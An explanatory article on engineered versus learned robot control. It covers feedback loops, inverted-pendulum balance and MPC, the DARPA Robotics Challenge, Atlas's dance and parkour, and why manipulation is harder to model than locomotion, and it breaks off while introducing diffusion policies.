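# Engineered Control, Machine Learning and the Modelling of a Robot's Surroundings

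## What a controller has to know about the robot and about its surroundings

Robot control is the branch of robotics that turns what a robot senses, and what people want from it, into commands for its motors. In engineered control, engineers write the rules for that conversion themselves, usually around an explicit mathematical model. Or they can have a computer learn the rules from recorded examples or from practice. Most robots now combine the two approaches, and roboticists disagree about how to divide the work between them.

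In 2021 the humanoid robot Atlas did backflips using control software that engineers had written by hand, according to Boston Dynamics' *Flipping the Script with Atlas*. Two years earlier, in *TRI Taking on the Hard Problems in Manipulation Research*, the roboticist Russ Tedrake described how a single fixed arm cleared a sink of dishes. It needed stereo cameras around the sink, neural networks to recognise the dishes, a planner to choose the next task and many nights of simulated tests. Even then, it handled only mugs, plates and silverware, and moved everything else to a discard bin.

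Learned control has since narrowed the gap but not closed it. In a demonstration dated January 27, 2026 (Ngo, 2026, *US's Figure AI humanoid robot completes longest fully autonomous task*), a humanoid unloaded and reloaded a dishwasher in four minutes without human help. The video shows that the robot can do the task, but the maker's own account, Figure's *Introducing Helix 02*, gives no success rate. At the 2026 World Humanoid Robot Games, a robot ran 100 metres in 8.64 seconds, faster than any human has. Yet no robot system can reliably do a household's laundry from basket to folded pile, according to The Conversation's *Humanoid robots can sprint and box* (2026).

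A common explanation is that engineers can model a robot's body but not the world around it. Judging this explanation requires knowing what a controller uses a model for and what other information it needs.

### Holding one joint at an angle

Nearly all robot control rests on a feedback loop: measure, compare with the target, correct, measure again. Take a robot's elbow that should hold the forearm level, at 1 radian (about 57°) on the joint's own scale. An encoder, a sensor that reads the joint's angle, gives 0.8 radians. Proportional-derivative (PD) control computes the motor's torque, or turning force, like this:

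torque = Kp × (target angle − measured angle) − Kd × angular velocity

The proportional term acts like a spring that pulls the joint towards the target, and the derivative term acts like a damper. *Introduction to Robotics Manipulation* (Duan, 2026) uses the same comparison. Suppose Kp is 50 newton-metres per radian, Kd is 10 newton-metres per radian per second, and the forearm's moment of inertia, its resistance to a change in rotation, is 0.5 kg·m². Suppose also that other software already cancels the forearm's weight. At rest at 0.8 radians, 0.2 radians short of the target, the joint gets 50 × 0.2 = 10 newton-metres and starts to turn. By 0.9 radians it is turning at about 0.63 radians per second. The spring term has shrunk to 5 newton-metres and the damper term has grown to 6.3, so the motor is already braking. The forearm closes 99% of the gap in about two thirds of a second and never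 overshoots. With Kd at zero and no friction, it would swing between 0.8 and 1.2 radians forever.

If the hand now holds a half-kilogram plate 0.4 metres from the elbow, the plate's weight adds a steady torque of about 2 newton-metres, which the formula leaves out. The forearm sags until the spring term balances this torque, at an error of 2 ÷ 50 = 0.04 radians, which leaves the hand about 1.6 centimetres too low. Dishwasher racks allow errors only on the scale of centimetres, according to Figure's *Helix Loads the Dishwasher*, so the sag could matter.

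Engineers have two standard ways to correct the sag. The first is to add an integral term, which accumulates the error over time and raises the torque until the error is gone. The resulting PID (proportional, integral, derivative) controller needs no information about the plate, but it corrects the sag only after it has appeared and keeps pushing for a moment after the hand lets go. The second is to add the 2 newton-metres in advance, which requires knowing the plate's mass.

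Strictly, "classical control" means older methods of this kind, of which PID is the best known. In popular usage, it covers nearly everything that came before neural networks, including model predictive control, which works quite differently. "Engineered control" is the safer term for the whole family.

Newer methods also run on top of such loops. Duan lists four nested loops in a modern robot arm, for the hand's position, the joint angles, the joint velocities and the motor current. A humanoid also needs a whole-body controller, a fast layer that turns desired poses into joint commands while keeping the robot balanced. This layer may be hand-written or learned.

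### State, model and policy

The state of a system is the set of numbers that, together with the actions taken, determines what happens next. For the elbow with an empty hand, the state is the angle and the angular velocity. When the hand holds an unknown plate, the state must also include the plate's mass.

A model is a rule that predicts the next state from the present state and an action. In steps of a hundredth of a second, the elbow's model is short:

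new angle = old angle + 0.01 × velocity

new velocity = old velocity + 0.01 × torque ÷ 0.5

A torque of 10 newton-metres therefore adds 0.2 radians per second in one step. The general form of this update is x[n+1] = f(x[n], u[n]), where x is the state, u is the action and n is the step number. The function f may come from textbook physics, or a neural network may learn it from data.

A policy is a function from what the robot senses to what it does. The PD formula is a very small policy, though in current robotics the word usually means a neural network. A policy need not contain a model. The PD formula makes no predictions; the engineer used a model earlier, when choosing Kp and Kd so that the joint would not overshoot.

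### The robot's own state and the state of everything else

A humanoid with thirty joints has thirty joint angles and thirty joint velocities. The position and orientation of its trunk, and the rates at which they change, add twelve more numbers, for a total of 72. Robots obtain these through proprioception, the sensing of their own bodies, using joint encoders, force sensors and an inertial sensor that registers rotation and acceleration. The robot reads the joint values directly but has to calculate the trunk's speed over the ground from a few quantities and known geometry. The list of quantities stays the same from day to day, and the manufacturer knows the mass and length of every part.

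There is no such list for the surroundings. Boston Dynamics writes that Atlas balances with its inertial, joint and force sensors but needs a camera and perception software to find the obstacles it has to cross. The camera delivers coloured or depth-coded pixels, and software has to infer from them what is there. *Deep Perception for Manipulation* (Huang, 2026) describes the problem real robots face as a partially observable Markov decision process, in which the state exists but the robot receives only observations that depend on it. Some quantities, such as friction and mass, hardly show in an image, and touch is often a better source for them. Objects can also be out of view. In *HomeBody* (Huh, Gu and colleagues, 2026), a humanoid in a kitchen new to it had to fetch medicine that its camera could not see at that moment, so the system kept earlier camera frames as a spatial memory.

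For a sink of dishes, both the number of variables needed to describe the scene and some of their values are unknown. There may be four plates or nine, some under others. A shirt has no joints to count, and fully describing its shape would take thousands of numbers.

These difficulties matter most in manipulation. *Toward Robotic Manipulation* (Mason, 2018) considers several definitions of the word and settles on "an agent's control of its environment through selective contact". This definition covers more than grasping, including wiping, polishing, or holding down a stack of papers in a wind. It also places the thing to be controlled outside the robot. The same point appears on a slide in MIT's *Introduction* (2025), the opening lecture of its manipulation course: "we're not just controlling the arm". The state of the system under control combines the robot's state with the environment's,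 but the motors act directly only on the robot, so a plate moves only if the hand moves it.

Walking is also control through contact. Mason observes that, apart from the choice of reference frame, a walking robot could count as one that manipulates the Earth, so the physics does not cleanly separate the two activities. In practice, they differ in what the robot touches. The ground is a single object that barely moves, and on a running track it is the same at every step. In a sink, each point where plate, finger and steel can touch may be separated, sticking or sliding. Roboticists call a combination of these states across all the points a contact mode, and four points allow 3⁴ = 81 modes. Tedrake (2020) notes in *Robotic Manipulation* that changes of mode also make the motion less smooth than much of control theory assumes.

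A robot does not need to know the full state of a kitchen, and how much it does need to know depends on the task. To pick up random clutter and drop it in a bin, Tedrake writes, a robot can make do with rough geometry and need not tell a toothbrush from a plush toy. To place a mug in a rack, the robot needs to know the mug's shape, position and orientation. Good technique can reduce how much it needs to know. Tedrake suggests that people putting a plate into a dishwasher loosen their grip, come in at an angle and deliberately touch one side of the slat, so that the plate turns into place. This lets them place the plate accurately without knowing the position precisely. A good strategy can therefore substitute for a good model, which is one reason to doubt that modelling difficulty explains everything.

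Designers also differ on whether the software should represent the state explicitly. In a modular design, as Huang describes it, a perception module produces an explicit description, such as a list of objects and their poses, and a planner uses it to choose actions. In an end-to-end design, one network maps images to actions, and any information it extracts about the scene remains in its internal activations. Engineers can inspect and correct an explicit description, but someone has to decide in advance what it should include.

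### Ways to produce a controller

Trajectory optimisation computes a whole motion in advance. The engineer supplies a model, a starting state, limits such as the maximum torque of each motor, and a quantity to minimise, such as energy used plus distance from the desired final pose. A solver searches for the sequence of actions that minimises this quantity while staying within the limits and consistent with the model at every step. The solution is valid only from that starting state, which makes the problem tractable. Methods that compute the best action for every possible state lay a grid over the states, and *Underactuated Robotics* (Tedrake, 2024) reports that they stop scaling at about four or five dimensions. With ten grid values for each of a humanoid's 72 state variables, the grid would have 10⁷² points. The size of a trajectory problem grows only in proportion to the number of state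 variables.

Model predictive control (MPC) turns this into feedback. The controller measures the current state, optimises a short motion from there, carries out the first part, and then repeats the process. A push or a slipping foot changes the starting state of the next calculation. MPC needs a state that the robot can measure or estimate in time and a model that predicts well over the short motion. Engineers can usually supply both for the robot's body.

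Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a policy by trial and error. The engineer writes a reward, a score for each moment of behaviour, and an algorithm adjusts the policy so that the total score tends to rise. Robot policies are trained mostly in simulation, where falls do no damage and many copies can run at once. Figure reports that it trained the balancing layer of its Helix 02 system in more than 200,000 parallel simulated environments. The finished policy may contain no model, but engineers still have to build one into the simulator, so RL in simulation moves the modelling from the robot to the training computer.

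Imitation learning trains a policy to reproduce demonstrated behaviour. Its simplest form, behaviour cloning, fits a network to recorded pairs of observation and action so that its actions are as close as possible to the demonstrator's. It requires neither a reward nor a model of the objects, and the observations can include camera images as well as proprioception. The network usually outputs joint or hand velocities, Tedrake notes, and a low-level controller much like the elbow's drives the motors. A well-known weakness is distribution shift, in which a small error takes the robot to a situation that no demonstration covered, and its next error is likely to be larger.

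The demonstrations often come from teleoperation, in which a person steers the robot remotely. They are expensive because there is no archive of robot movements comparable to the text on the internet. MarketWatch's *Can a $55,000 robot load the dishwasher?* (2026) describes a company, Tau, that sends remotely steered humanoids to clean customers' homes and charges low prices in exchange for the recordings.

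Simulation has its own weakness, the sim-to-real gap, which is the difference between how a policy performs in simulation and on the real robot. Engineers usually address this with domain randomisation. The simulator varies quantities such as mass, friction and delay between trials, so that the policy learns to tolerate a range that should include the real values. For the elbow, one would draw the plate's mass at random between, say, zero and one kilogram, and reward the policy for holding the forearm level at every mass. The policy then does not need to be given the mass. But the engineer has to identify which quantities to vary, and they are easier to identify for a motor than for a kitchen.

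For a long time, many roboticists thought manipulation could not be simulated. Tedrake recalls that around 2015 his students, who routinely simulated walking robots, told him so. Contact among many objects was hard to compute, and simulated camera images were too crude. Both have improved greatly. By 2019 his team could generate random mugs, from espresso cups to fat cylinders, under random lighting, and collect a list of failures every morning. The system they were testing was largely designed by people, which shows that simulation is useful for engineered systems as well as learned ones.

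### Four views of the division of labour

One view is that engineers should write the controller for the robot's body, whose physics they know, and use learning for whatever depends on objects and scenes. Another is that learning should produce both, because the robot and its environment form what Figure calls "a single coupled system" and dividing control between two controllers splits that system. A third is that engineers should extend their methods to the surroundings and give the controller an explicit model of the objects it handles, as Atlas's engineers did for a heavy plank in Boston Dynamics' *Picking Up Momentum*. A fourth is that the robot should plan with a learned world model, which predicts, often as images or compressed features, how the surroundings will change after an action.

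## How engineered controllers made humanoids run, flip and dance

Engineers built robots that ran under hand-written control decades before there were learned controllers to compare them with. In the early 1980s Marc Raibert, who later founded Boston Dynamics, built machines that hopped on one springy leg. A one-legged hopper cannot stand still, so it has to balance constantly, but it has no other legs to coordinate. In *Legged Robots*, Raibert (1986) splits the control into three nearly independent parts. The first thrusts with the leg at each bounce to maintain the hopping height. The second swings the leg during flight so that the foot lands in the right place for the desired speed. The third turns the hip while the foot is on the ground to keep the body upright.

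The controller regulates the machine's speed mainly by choosing where to place the foot. Suppose the machine travels at 2 metres per second and each ground contact lasts 0.2 seconds, so the body moves 0.4 metres per contact. If the foot lands 0.2 metres ahead of the body, the body slows down during the first half of the contact and speeds up equally during the second. Landing the foot further forward slows the machine, and landing it further back speeds it up.

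The parts affected one another, and Raibert treated these interactions as disturbances for the feedback to correct. Sensors measured the body's pitch, the hip angle, the leg's length, the tension in its spring and whether the foot touched the ground. Apart from this contact, they measured nothing about the room. A laboratory computer recalculated the commands every 8 milliseconds. The first machine could move only in a vertical plane, but *Experiments in Balance With a 3D One-Legged Hopping Machine* (Raibert, Chepponis and Brown, 1984) reports that nearly the same rules balanced a machine that moved freely on an open floor. A two-legged version, again held in a plane, ran at 9.5 miles per hour (15 km/h).

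### A robot as an upside-down pendulum

The physics behind foot placement fits in one line. Picture a robot from the side, standing on a single point at position p. Its centre of mass, the average position of all its mass, is at horizontal position x and stays at height h. Because the height is constant, the ground pushes up with exactly the robot's weight, mg. If the body is not starting to spin either, the ground force must point from the foot straight through the centre of mass, since a force along any other line would turn the body. The horizontal part of the force is therefore (x − p)/h times the vertical part, or mg(x − p)/h. Dividing by the mass m gives the horizontal acceleration:

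x'' = (g/h)(x − p)

Roboticists call this the linear inverted pendulum. If the centre of mass is ahead of the foot, it accelerates forward, which takes it further ahead. Mass cancels out of the equation of motion, so a heavy robot and a light one of the same height fall at the same rate.

If h = 0.9 metres, g/h is about 10.9 and its square root, ω, is about 3.3 per second. Combining the position x and the velocity v into one quantity, ξ = x + v/ω, turns the pendulum equation into ξ' = ω(ξ − p). The gap between ξ and the foot position p therefore grows exponentially, doubling every 0.21 seconds, so an error of 1 centimetre becomes 16 centimetres in 0.84 seconds. That is fast for a person, but Raibert's computer could have issued 26 corrections before the first doubling.

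The robot can use the same quantity to choose where to step. If it puts its foot at ξ, the gap is zero, ξ stops moving, and the centre of mass coasts to rest above the foot. *Capture Point* (Pratt, Carff and colleagues, 2006) gave this spot its name. Suppose a push gives a robot standing over its foot a speed of 0.4 metres per second. The capture point jumps to 0.4 ÷ 3.3 = 0.12 metres ahead, and an immediate step there would stop the robot. But the leg takes time to swing, and if the step lasts 0.21 seconds, the capture point will be 0.24 metres from the old foot when the new one lands.

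A real robot can keep its balance in more ways than a pendulum on a point. With a flat sole, the controller can shift the pressure towards the toes, so the robot doesn't need to step while the capture point lies under the foot. Lunging with the trunk or windmilling the arms widens the capture point into a region. Pratt and colleagues note that walking does not require exact foot placement, because the only strict requirement is usually to arrive without falling. If a foot lands 2 centimetres off, the error grows to about 8 centimetres after 0.42 seconds, which the next step can correct.

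The controller can work out x, h, v and p from proprioception and the known masses of the robot's parts. It needs the surroundings only to provide firm ground with enough grip at the landing spot. In the example, the new foot lands 0.15 metres ahead of the centre of mass, so the friction coefficient must be at least 0.15 ÷ 0.9 ≈ 0.17, and a dry floor usually offers several times that.

A pendulum can model a humanoid with thirty joints because, as Tedrake explains, the motion of the centre of mass follows exactly from the outside forces, however many joints the robot has. The model is approximate because it ignores whether the limbs can reach and the motors can supply the forces, and because it assumes a constant height and no change in spin. He compares the feet to thrusters on a spacecraft that work only while they touch the ground, can push but not pull, and must be off while they move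 to a new place.

### Optimising the next few steps

The pendulum is enough for choosing a step. In a jump the height changes and the body may rotate, so engineers use a fuller model and have a computer optimise the forces. *Nonlinear Stochastic Trajectory Optimization for Centroidal Momentum Motion Generation of Legged Robots* (2022) gives a standard version. Its state s has nine numbers: three each for the position c of the centre of mass, the linear momentum l and the angular momentum κ. The actions are the forces fᵢ at the contact points pᵢ. With time steps of length Δ, the problem is roughly this:

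minimise final cost(s[N]) + the sum of running cost(s[k], f[k]) for k = 0 to N − 1

subject to

c[k+1] = c[k] + Δ × l[k] ÷ m

l[k+1] = l[k] + Δ × (sum of fᵢ[k] + weight)

κ[k+1] = κ[k] + Δ × sum of (pᵢ − c[k]) × fᵢ[k]

vertical force ≥ 0, and each sideways force ≤ μ × vertical force

s[0] = the measured state

The running cost might be the squared distance from a desired motion plus a small penalty for large forces. The next three lines describe the dynamics. Velocity changes position, forces and weight change linear momentum, and forces that act off-centre change angular momentum (in that line, the second × is a vector product). The friction limits keep the feet from pulling on the ground or slipping. With a friction coefficient μ of 0.6, a foot carrying 1,000 newtons can push sideways with at most 600 newtons. The last line provides feedback, because MPC solves the problem again from each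 new measurement.

N sets the horizon, which is how far ahead the controller optimises. *Modeling and Control of Legged Robots*, a survey chapter, reports that looking about two steps ahead is typically enough to keep a walking robot from making a move that leads to a fall. At 0.8 seconds per step and 0.05 seconds per interval, two steps make N = 32. If one foot is on the ground at a time and presses at its four corners, each interval has 12 unknown force components, so the whole horizon has 384. A computer can solve a problem of that size many times a second.

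The chapter compares the walking software of Honda's Asimo, Toyota's Partner, the small Nao and many other humanoids. It concludes that they all use variants of MPC for the centre of mass relative to the contact points, and that "the rest is details." The approach is still in use, and *Grounding the three-dimensional divergent component of motion* (Schuller et al., 2026) builds on the same family of models.

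### Why feet are easier than fingers

Contact makes manipulation hard, and walking also involves constant contact. The optimisation above still works largely because a separate planner, or a person, has already picked the contact points pᵢ and the times at which each foot is on the ground. The solver takes these as inputs. If it also had to determine whether each of the two feet was down at each of the 32 instants, there would be 4³² combinations, or about 2 × 10¹⁹. Most would be absurd, but the solver would still need a way to rule them out. Walking and running have a natural schedule, left then right, that engineers can write down in advance.

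It also helps that the ground barely moves, because the state then needs no variables for it. Engineers usually assume that a foot sticks where it lands. The survey chapter calls this a strong assumption, since the physics of impacts at several points is still an open problem, but it does little harm when the controller sets the feet down gently.

Once these conditions fail, engineered locomotion gets hard too. The chapter describes the full optimisation as overwhelming on rough or cluttered terrain, where a robot might also use its hands, knees or a wall. Engineers made it manageable by choosing the contacts before the motion, but this approach can fail to find a solution even when one exists. On gravel or rubble, the robot also has to make its own footholds, because the material won't bear weight until a foot compacts it. The laws of motion and the well-measured robot are the same in these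 cases, which suggests that the number and predictability of contacts matter more than whether engineers are modelling the robot or its surroundings.

A backflip suits a robot especially well because the robot touches nothing for most of it. During the flight, the centre of mass follows a parabola that no controller can change, and the angular momentum stays constant. In a 0.6-second flight that starts and ends at the same height, the centre of mass rises 0.44 metres, and the body has to average 600° per second to turn once. Tucking the legs helps, since halving the body's moment of inertia doubles its rate of turn. The outcome depends almost entirely on the take-off and the robot's posture, which the robot can sense and control.

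Part of a robot's stability in a somersault can come without active control. MIT News describes how Robert Playter, later chief executive of Boston Dynamics, studied a somersaulting doll that turned stably when its arms swung up and down at the same frequency as its rotation. The surroundings matter again at the landing, because if the floor is 5 centimetres lower than planned, the robot falls for another 0.017 seconds and, at its average rate of turn, over-rotates by 10°.

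### Operators at the 2015 DARPA Robotics Challenge

Robots that balance well still need information about where to go and what to touch. In the best-known demonstrations of engineered humanoids, people supplied much of it.

Disasters such as Fukushima motivated the DARPA Robotics Challenge, a contest run by the US defence research agency, according to MIT's team. The aim was for robots to do useful work in places too dangerous for people. According to Robohub's *DARPA Robotics Challenge leaves brilliant PR legacy*, 23 teams competed in the 2015 finals. Each had an hour for eight tasks, including driving a car, opening a door, turning a valve and cutting a wall with a drill. The robots carried their own power, and the organisers degraded the radio link to the operators.

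Atkeson, Babu and colleagues, in *What Happened at the DARPA Robotics Challenge, and Why?*, collected the teams' own reports of what went wrong and checked videos of the event. The teams divided the work between people and software in similar ways. Software planned the walking, though operators could adjust footsteps, and kept the robot balanced without help. People located the objects, and in many teams software then refined each object's position and size using camera and laser data. Most teams stored a single plan for each task because the tasks were known in advance.

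A second paper, *No Falls, No Resets* (Atkeson, Babu and colleagues, 2015), shows what this meant for one valve. The team's operators steered their Atlas to the right area, recognised the valve in a camera image and drew a line across it. The software then separated the valve from the background and worked out its position, which gave the robot the geometry it needed to put its fingers inside the handle and turn it.

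Atkeson and colleagues found no evidence that any robot in the finals fell because it moved too fast for its controller, although the event is remembered online for videos of robots falling over. All of the top six teams, however, had a major operator error that led to a fall, a long delay or a failed task. Other failures came from small mismatches between the world and the software's assumptions. One team had trouble with a drill bit slightly longer than the one it had practised with. Another robot's estimate of the ground height was off by 4 centimetres, and it fell as it came off the rough terrain. The teams reported these failures themselves and may prefer some explanations to others, but blaming their own operators does not make them look good.

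The robots' bodies were also less well understood than the pendulum model might suggest. The researchers list errors they had found in models of simple robots with rigid links: wrong masses, friction that changed with oil leaks and dirt, variable delays, and parts that bent. Programming bugs remained after months of testing, and the forearms of the Atlas robots kept breaking. The robots could balance despite an imperfect model because feedback corrected the errors before they grew.

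Both papers came from the same team, whose software used this. It compared the robot's motion with the pendulum equation, attributed any unexplained acceleration to an outside force or an error in the estimated centre of mass, and shifted the capture point to match. On a 100-kilogram robot with its centre of mass at 0.9 metres, a steady sideways force of 80 newtons shifts the point by 80 × 0.9 ÷ 981 = 0.07 metres. When the shifted point came too close to the edge of the feet, the robot froze and waited for its operator. During the drill task in the finals, a forearm failed, wedged the drill into the wall and pushed the robot backwards. The software had no model of drills jamming in walls, but it detected the push, stopped the arm and prevented a fall. The robot walked slowly, at four seconds per step, and the team was the only one to try every task on both days without a fall or physical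 rescue.

This safeguard only detected trouble, and the operator still had to work out what had happened. The robots also avoided helpful contacts. None used the stair railings in the finals or put a hand on a wall to steady itself, although people do so routinely. Poor arm hardware was part of the reason, but the researchers also blame the control methods. They write that extra contacts make a task "mechanically easier, but algorithmically more complicated". Each new contact changes the structure of the optimisation, and the motor commands can jump when that happens.

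### Choreographers for the 2020 dance

At the end of 2020, Boston Dynamics released a video of Atlas dancing to "Do You Love Me" with the company's other robots. Aaron Saunders, the company's head of engineering, explained the method in IEEE Spectrum's *How Boston Dynamics Taught Its Robots to Dance*. Dancers and a choreographer proposed moves, and engineers tried them in simulation to see whether Atlas was strong and fast enough. Together they adjusted the moves until the robot could perform them. The controller then used MPC to perform the finished steps, correcting forces and balance as Atlas moved. The tools improved so much during the project that the team made one ballet move in a single day, the day before filming.

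Saunders said Atlas used no learning controller at the time because the existing methods were reliable and the team had not reached their limits. But Interconnects' *Boston Dynamics*, a commentary from the following weeks, says the company used imitation learning to produce a policy. Saunders's first-hand account is the better evidence. The disagreement may be partly about wording, since the engineers did start from human movements, and an optimiser can use a person's motion as a target without a learned policy.

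The project took a year and a half and filming took two days, according to The Robot Report. Atlas sometimes stumbled and fell, but it could repeat the routine quite reliably. Saunders thought dancing demanded more of the motors than parkour did, and the team upgraded the hardware for it. In terms of perception, though, the routine was one of the easiest things Atlas had done. The floor was flat and the choreography set each robot's position in advance, so Atlas didn't need to find anything in the room.

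### The 2021 parkour course

Perception drove Atlas's moves on the 2021 parkour course, according to Scott Kuindersma, who led the Atlas team. He says in Boston Dynamics' report on the filming that the robot's dance and an earlier gymnastics routine adjusted for balance but did not sense the environment.

Marion (2021), the engineer in charge of Atlas's perception software, describes the system in *How Boston Dynamics makes Atlas run, flip & vault*. When Atlas has to jump onto a box, a depth camera measures distances to many points in the scene 15 times a second. An algorithm groups points that lie on the same plane, which yields the flat faces of the box. The software tracks these faces from frame to frame, estimates the box's position and orientation, and keeps them in memory for a while after the box leaves the camera's view.

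Before the run, engineers prepare a map that lists templates of the obstacles and the stunt to perform at each, because flat faces alone do not show that the box is there to be jumped on. The distances in the map are approximate, so Atlas uses it to select which obstacles to look for and uses the camera to locate them exactly. The software then places the planned footsteps relative to the box it has found.

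Next, it picks the closest match from a library of motions that engineers made in advance with trajectory optimisation. They work out the details of a backflip at that earlier stage, such as how the limbs move at launch and in the tuck, because a slightly wrong combination can require more than a motor can deliver. Optimising ahead of time also reduces the computation the robot has to do on board.

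During the run, MPC starts from the library motion and changes the forces, posture and timing as needed. Its model covers the centre of mass, the momentum and the body's inertia, while other software handles the separate limbs. In Marion's example, the robot jumps from a platform 52 centimetres high, but the library has a jump from 40 centimetres. A body dropping from the higher platform lands 0.04 seconds later and 14% faster, and the optimiser can handle that difference without a new template. MPC also looks ahead, so it can prepare for a backflip while the robot is still completing the jump before it.

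The camera and the balance control therefore run at different speeds. Depth images arrive 0.067 seconds apart, and in that time the gap between a pendulum's capture point and its foot grows by about a quarter. Balance relies on the faster body sensors, so the camera is needed only to track the boxes, which do not move by themselves.

Atlas's limits show how much it relied on the person who made the map. When someone moved the box half a metre to the side, Atlas found it and jumped there. When the box was too far from its place on the map, Atlas failed to find it and stopped. Nothing in the published description suggests that the software could decide whether to vault an unfamiliar object, go around it or leave it alone. The software also did not need to estimate a box's weight or predict how it would slide. Those problems arose when Atlas carried a plank in 2023.

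MPC had its own limits. It could not turn a fast forward jog into a backflip, for instance, so engineers had to choose a sensible sequence of moves. The full course lasted almost 90 seconds, and every move had some chance of failing. If 30 moves each work 99% of the time and fail independently, the whole run succeeds 74% of the time. If one of those moves works only half the time, the figure drops to 37%.

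During filming, Atlas got the vault over a balance beam right about half the time. In the failed attempts it cleared the beam, then lost its balance and fell backwards. The vault was the only stunt in which the robot used its arm to push on an obstacle, but Kuindersma attributes the difficulty to the robot's build. Atlas had no spine or shoulder blades, a heavy torso and comparatively weak arms, so it could not copy a human vault, and the engineers had to search for a motion that its body could manage. By 2025, Futurism reports, Atlas was breakdancing with policies from reinforcement learning, so acrobatics no longer depended on engineers finding each such motion with an optimiser.

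## The case for engineering the body and learning the rest

Russ Tedrake has worked on both engineered and learned control. In Automated's *Russ Tedrake on Why Physical AI May Finally Be Different* (2026), he recalls that in 2004 his doctoral robot learned to walk in 20 minutes by reinforcement learning. As robots and tasks grew more complex, he turned to explicit models and optimisation. In the preface to his manipulation notes, he writes that the best model-based controllers far surpass learned ones in efficiency and guaranteed performance. He also explains why the theory behind model-based control has done so little for manipulation.

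That explanation supports the view that engineers should write the controller for the robot's body and use learning for whatever depends on objects and scenes. The theory's assumptions hold fairly well for a robot balancing on a floor, but much less well for a robot's hand in a sink.

### Where control theory's assumptions fail

Robust control, the branch of control theory that deals with uncertainty, aims for one controller that works across a range of conditions. According to Tedrake, it typically assumes that the dynamics are nearly smooth, so that a slightly different command has a slightly different result. It also assumes that a simple set or probability distribution can describe whatever the engineer doesn't know. The elbow of a robot arm holding a plate of unknown mass satisfies both assumptions. The mass lies between, say, zero and one kilogram, and doubling it doubles the sag of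 the forearm.

Contact makes the effects of a robot's motion less smooth. If a finger pushes on a half-kilogram plate at the bottom of a sink, with a friction coefficient of 0.4, the plate stays still until the force exceeds about 2 newtons, then slides. If the finger stops a millimetre short of the plate, small changes in its motion don't affect the plate, so an optimiser that works by small improvements has no information about how to adjust the motion. Suh and Tedrake (2020), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Linear Models for Visual Foresight*, had this problem with a robot that pushed diced carrots into a marked area of a cutting board. Most possible pushes touched no carrot, so their software tried a grid of pushes instead of refining one gradually.

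The uncertainty is also complex. Tedrake lists varied lighting and differing numbers of objects with unknown shapes and dynamics. An engineer can write the plate's mass as an interval, but can't describe the possible contents of a sink that way. In *Robust Control with Perception in the Loop*, Tedrake (2019) asked whether anyone could simulate everything in a kitchen, including napkins, ketchup and soba noodles. He hypothesized that nobody needs to, because a rich enough set of simulated scenes, plus continual improvement after deployment, would suffice.

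In the Fall 2025 edition of his notes, Tedrake still writes that, as far as he knows, none of the leading manipulation systems use rigorous control theory to govern when the robot touches or releases an object, even in the lowest layer of feedback. This is good evidence of current practice, especially because Tedrake would have liked to report otherwise, but it is weaker evidence of what engineers could do. He says that one aim of the notes is to change the situation.

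### Counting variables and contacts

The Atlas that Boston Dynamics used in 2025 has 50 joints. By a rough count, describing the state of its body takes 112 numbers, two for each joint and 12 for the trunk. Joint encoders supply most of these, and Tedrake describes such sensors as inexpensive, accurate and robust.

The robot needs 12 numbers to model each piece of a chopped carrot in front of it, with three for position, three for orientation and six for the rates at which these change. Twenty pieces therefore add 240 numbers, and no sensor reads any of them directly. One more cut adds another 12. Suh and Tedrake note that even the number of variables is hard to determine from an image of the board.

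If the pieces lie flat and stop moving when the push ends, two coordinates and an angle describe each one, and 60 numbers describe the whole pile, fewer than Atlas has for its own body. Suh and Tedrake assumed that friction dominates in this way, and their experiments supported the assumption. The harder problem for software is inferring these numbers from a picture in which the pieces overlap and look alike.

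The other count is of the ways a robot can make contact. Suppose it lifts a plate that can touch its thumb, two of its fingers, the dish below and the wall of the sink. If each of these five points has three possible states, there are 3⁵ = 243 contact modes. If the mode can change at each of ten steps, there are 243¹⁰ sequences, or about 7 × 10²³. A computer checking a billion sequences a second would need about 23 million years to check them all.

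A planner doesn't have to check every possible sequence of contacts, because physics rules out most of them and some newer solvers avoid the enumeration by smoothing the contacts. Walking also has an enormous number of possible sequences, but a left-right schedule fixes the order before the solver starts. An engineer can't write such a schedule for picking up a plate, because the right order depends on how the dishes lie. Tedrake describes how one might tip the plate up and slide it along the fingers, then along the sink or the other dishes, until the grip is good enough.

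### Letting a network choose the state

Cameras are also difficult to model. In his notes on imitation learning, Tedrake writes that control theorists have satisfying answers to almost any problem of dynamics and control but, with rare exceptions, "didn't do computer vision". They normally start from a sensor model, a rule that gives the sensor's reading for each state. The rule is one line long for an encoder, but for a camera it may be a full video-game renderer, which the controller has to invert to recover the scene from the picture.

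Switching on a lamp may change most of the 921,600 numbers in a 640 × 480 colour image, even though no plate has moved. Tedrake concludes that turning images into something useful for control depends more on the statistics of natural scenes than on the physics of light. Those statistics have to come from data.

A visuomotor policy avoids the problem by mapping camera images directly to actions. In the usual design, a perception network compresses the image into a list of, say, 64 numbers, and a policy network combines the list with proprioception to output an action. Training adjusts both networks to reduce the difference between this action and the demonstrator's. The list therefore comes to contain whatever helps predict the action, and its length stays the same whether there are twenty pieces of carrot on the board or forty. If the outline of the pile is enough for the task, the network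 doesn't need to represent individual pieces.

The policy can also use cues that an engineer might have thrown away. Tedrake once asked his students whether they would keep colour or depth if they could have only one. They chose colour, because many tasks are ambiguous in a depth image. Depth was enough for Atlas on the 2021 parkour course, where the robot used it to find the flat faces of boxes.

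Tedrake's 2019 slides describe an intermediate design, a system that handled unfamiliar mugs and shoes without a template of their shape. A network located a few labelled points on the object, and engineers expressed the task as costs and constraints on those points. But someone had to choose the points, and Suh and Tedrake saw no clear way to do that for a pile of small pieces.

Suh and Tedrake solved the carrot problem with a simple linear model. It treats the image itself as the state and assumes that each pixel after a push is a weighted sum of the pixels before it. They computed the weights with least squares, the standard method for fitting a line to points, using 1,000 pairs of images for each of five push lengths. They wrote the rest of the controller by hand. It measures the average distance between the carrot pixels and the target area and picks the push that should reduce it most.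 The linear model predicted better and gathered the carrots better than the deep networks they trained on the same amount of data.

The task was narrow, with one type of push and carrots that stood out clearly from the board. Even so, the result separates two claims that are often made together, because the controller needed data about how piles move but not a neural network or a learned policy.

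Tedrake also argues for learning from people because the physics often does not fully specify the task, and people bring a great deal of common sense even to simple chores. A perfect simulator of cloth could predict every fold in a shirt but not which folds count as neat. Demonstrations supply some of that knowledge along with the motion, so there would still be some reason to learn even with better models of the surroundings.

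### How a policy turns noise into a motion

People also do the same task in different ways, and simple behaviour cloning handles this badly. *Diffusion Policy* (Chi, Xu et al., 2023) illustrates the problem with a robot that pushes a T-shaped block onto a target. The arm can go round either side of the block from some positions. If a move to the left is −1, a move to the right is +1, and half the demonstrations go each way, a network that minimises squared error learns the average, 0, which takes the arm straight into the block.

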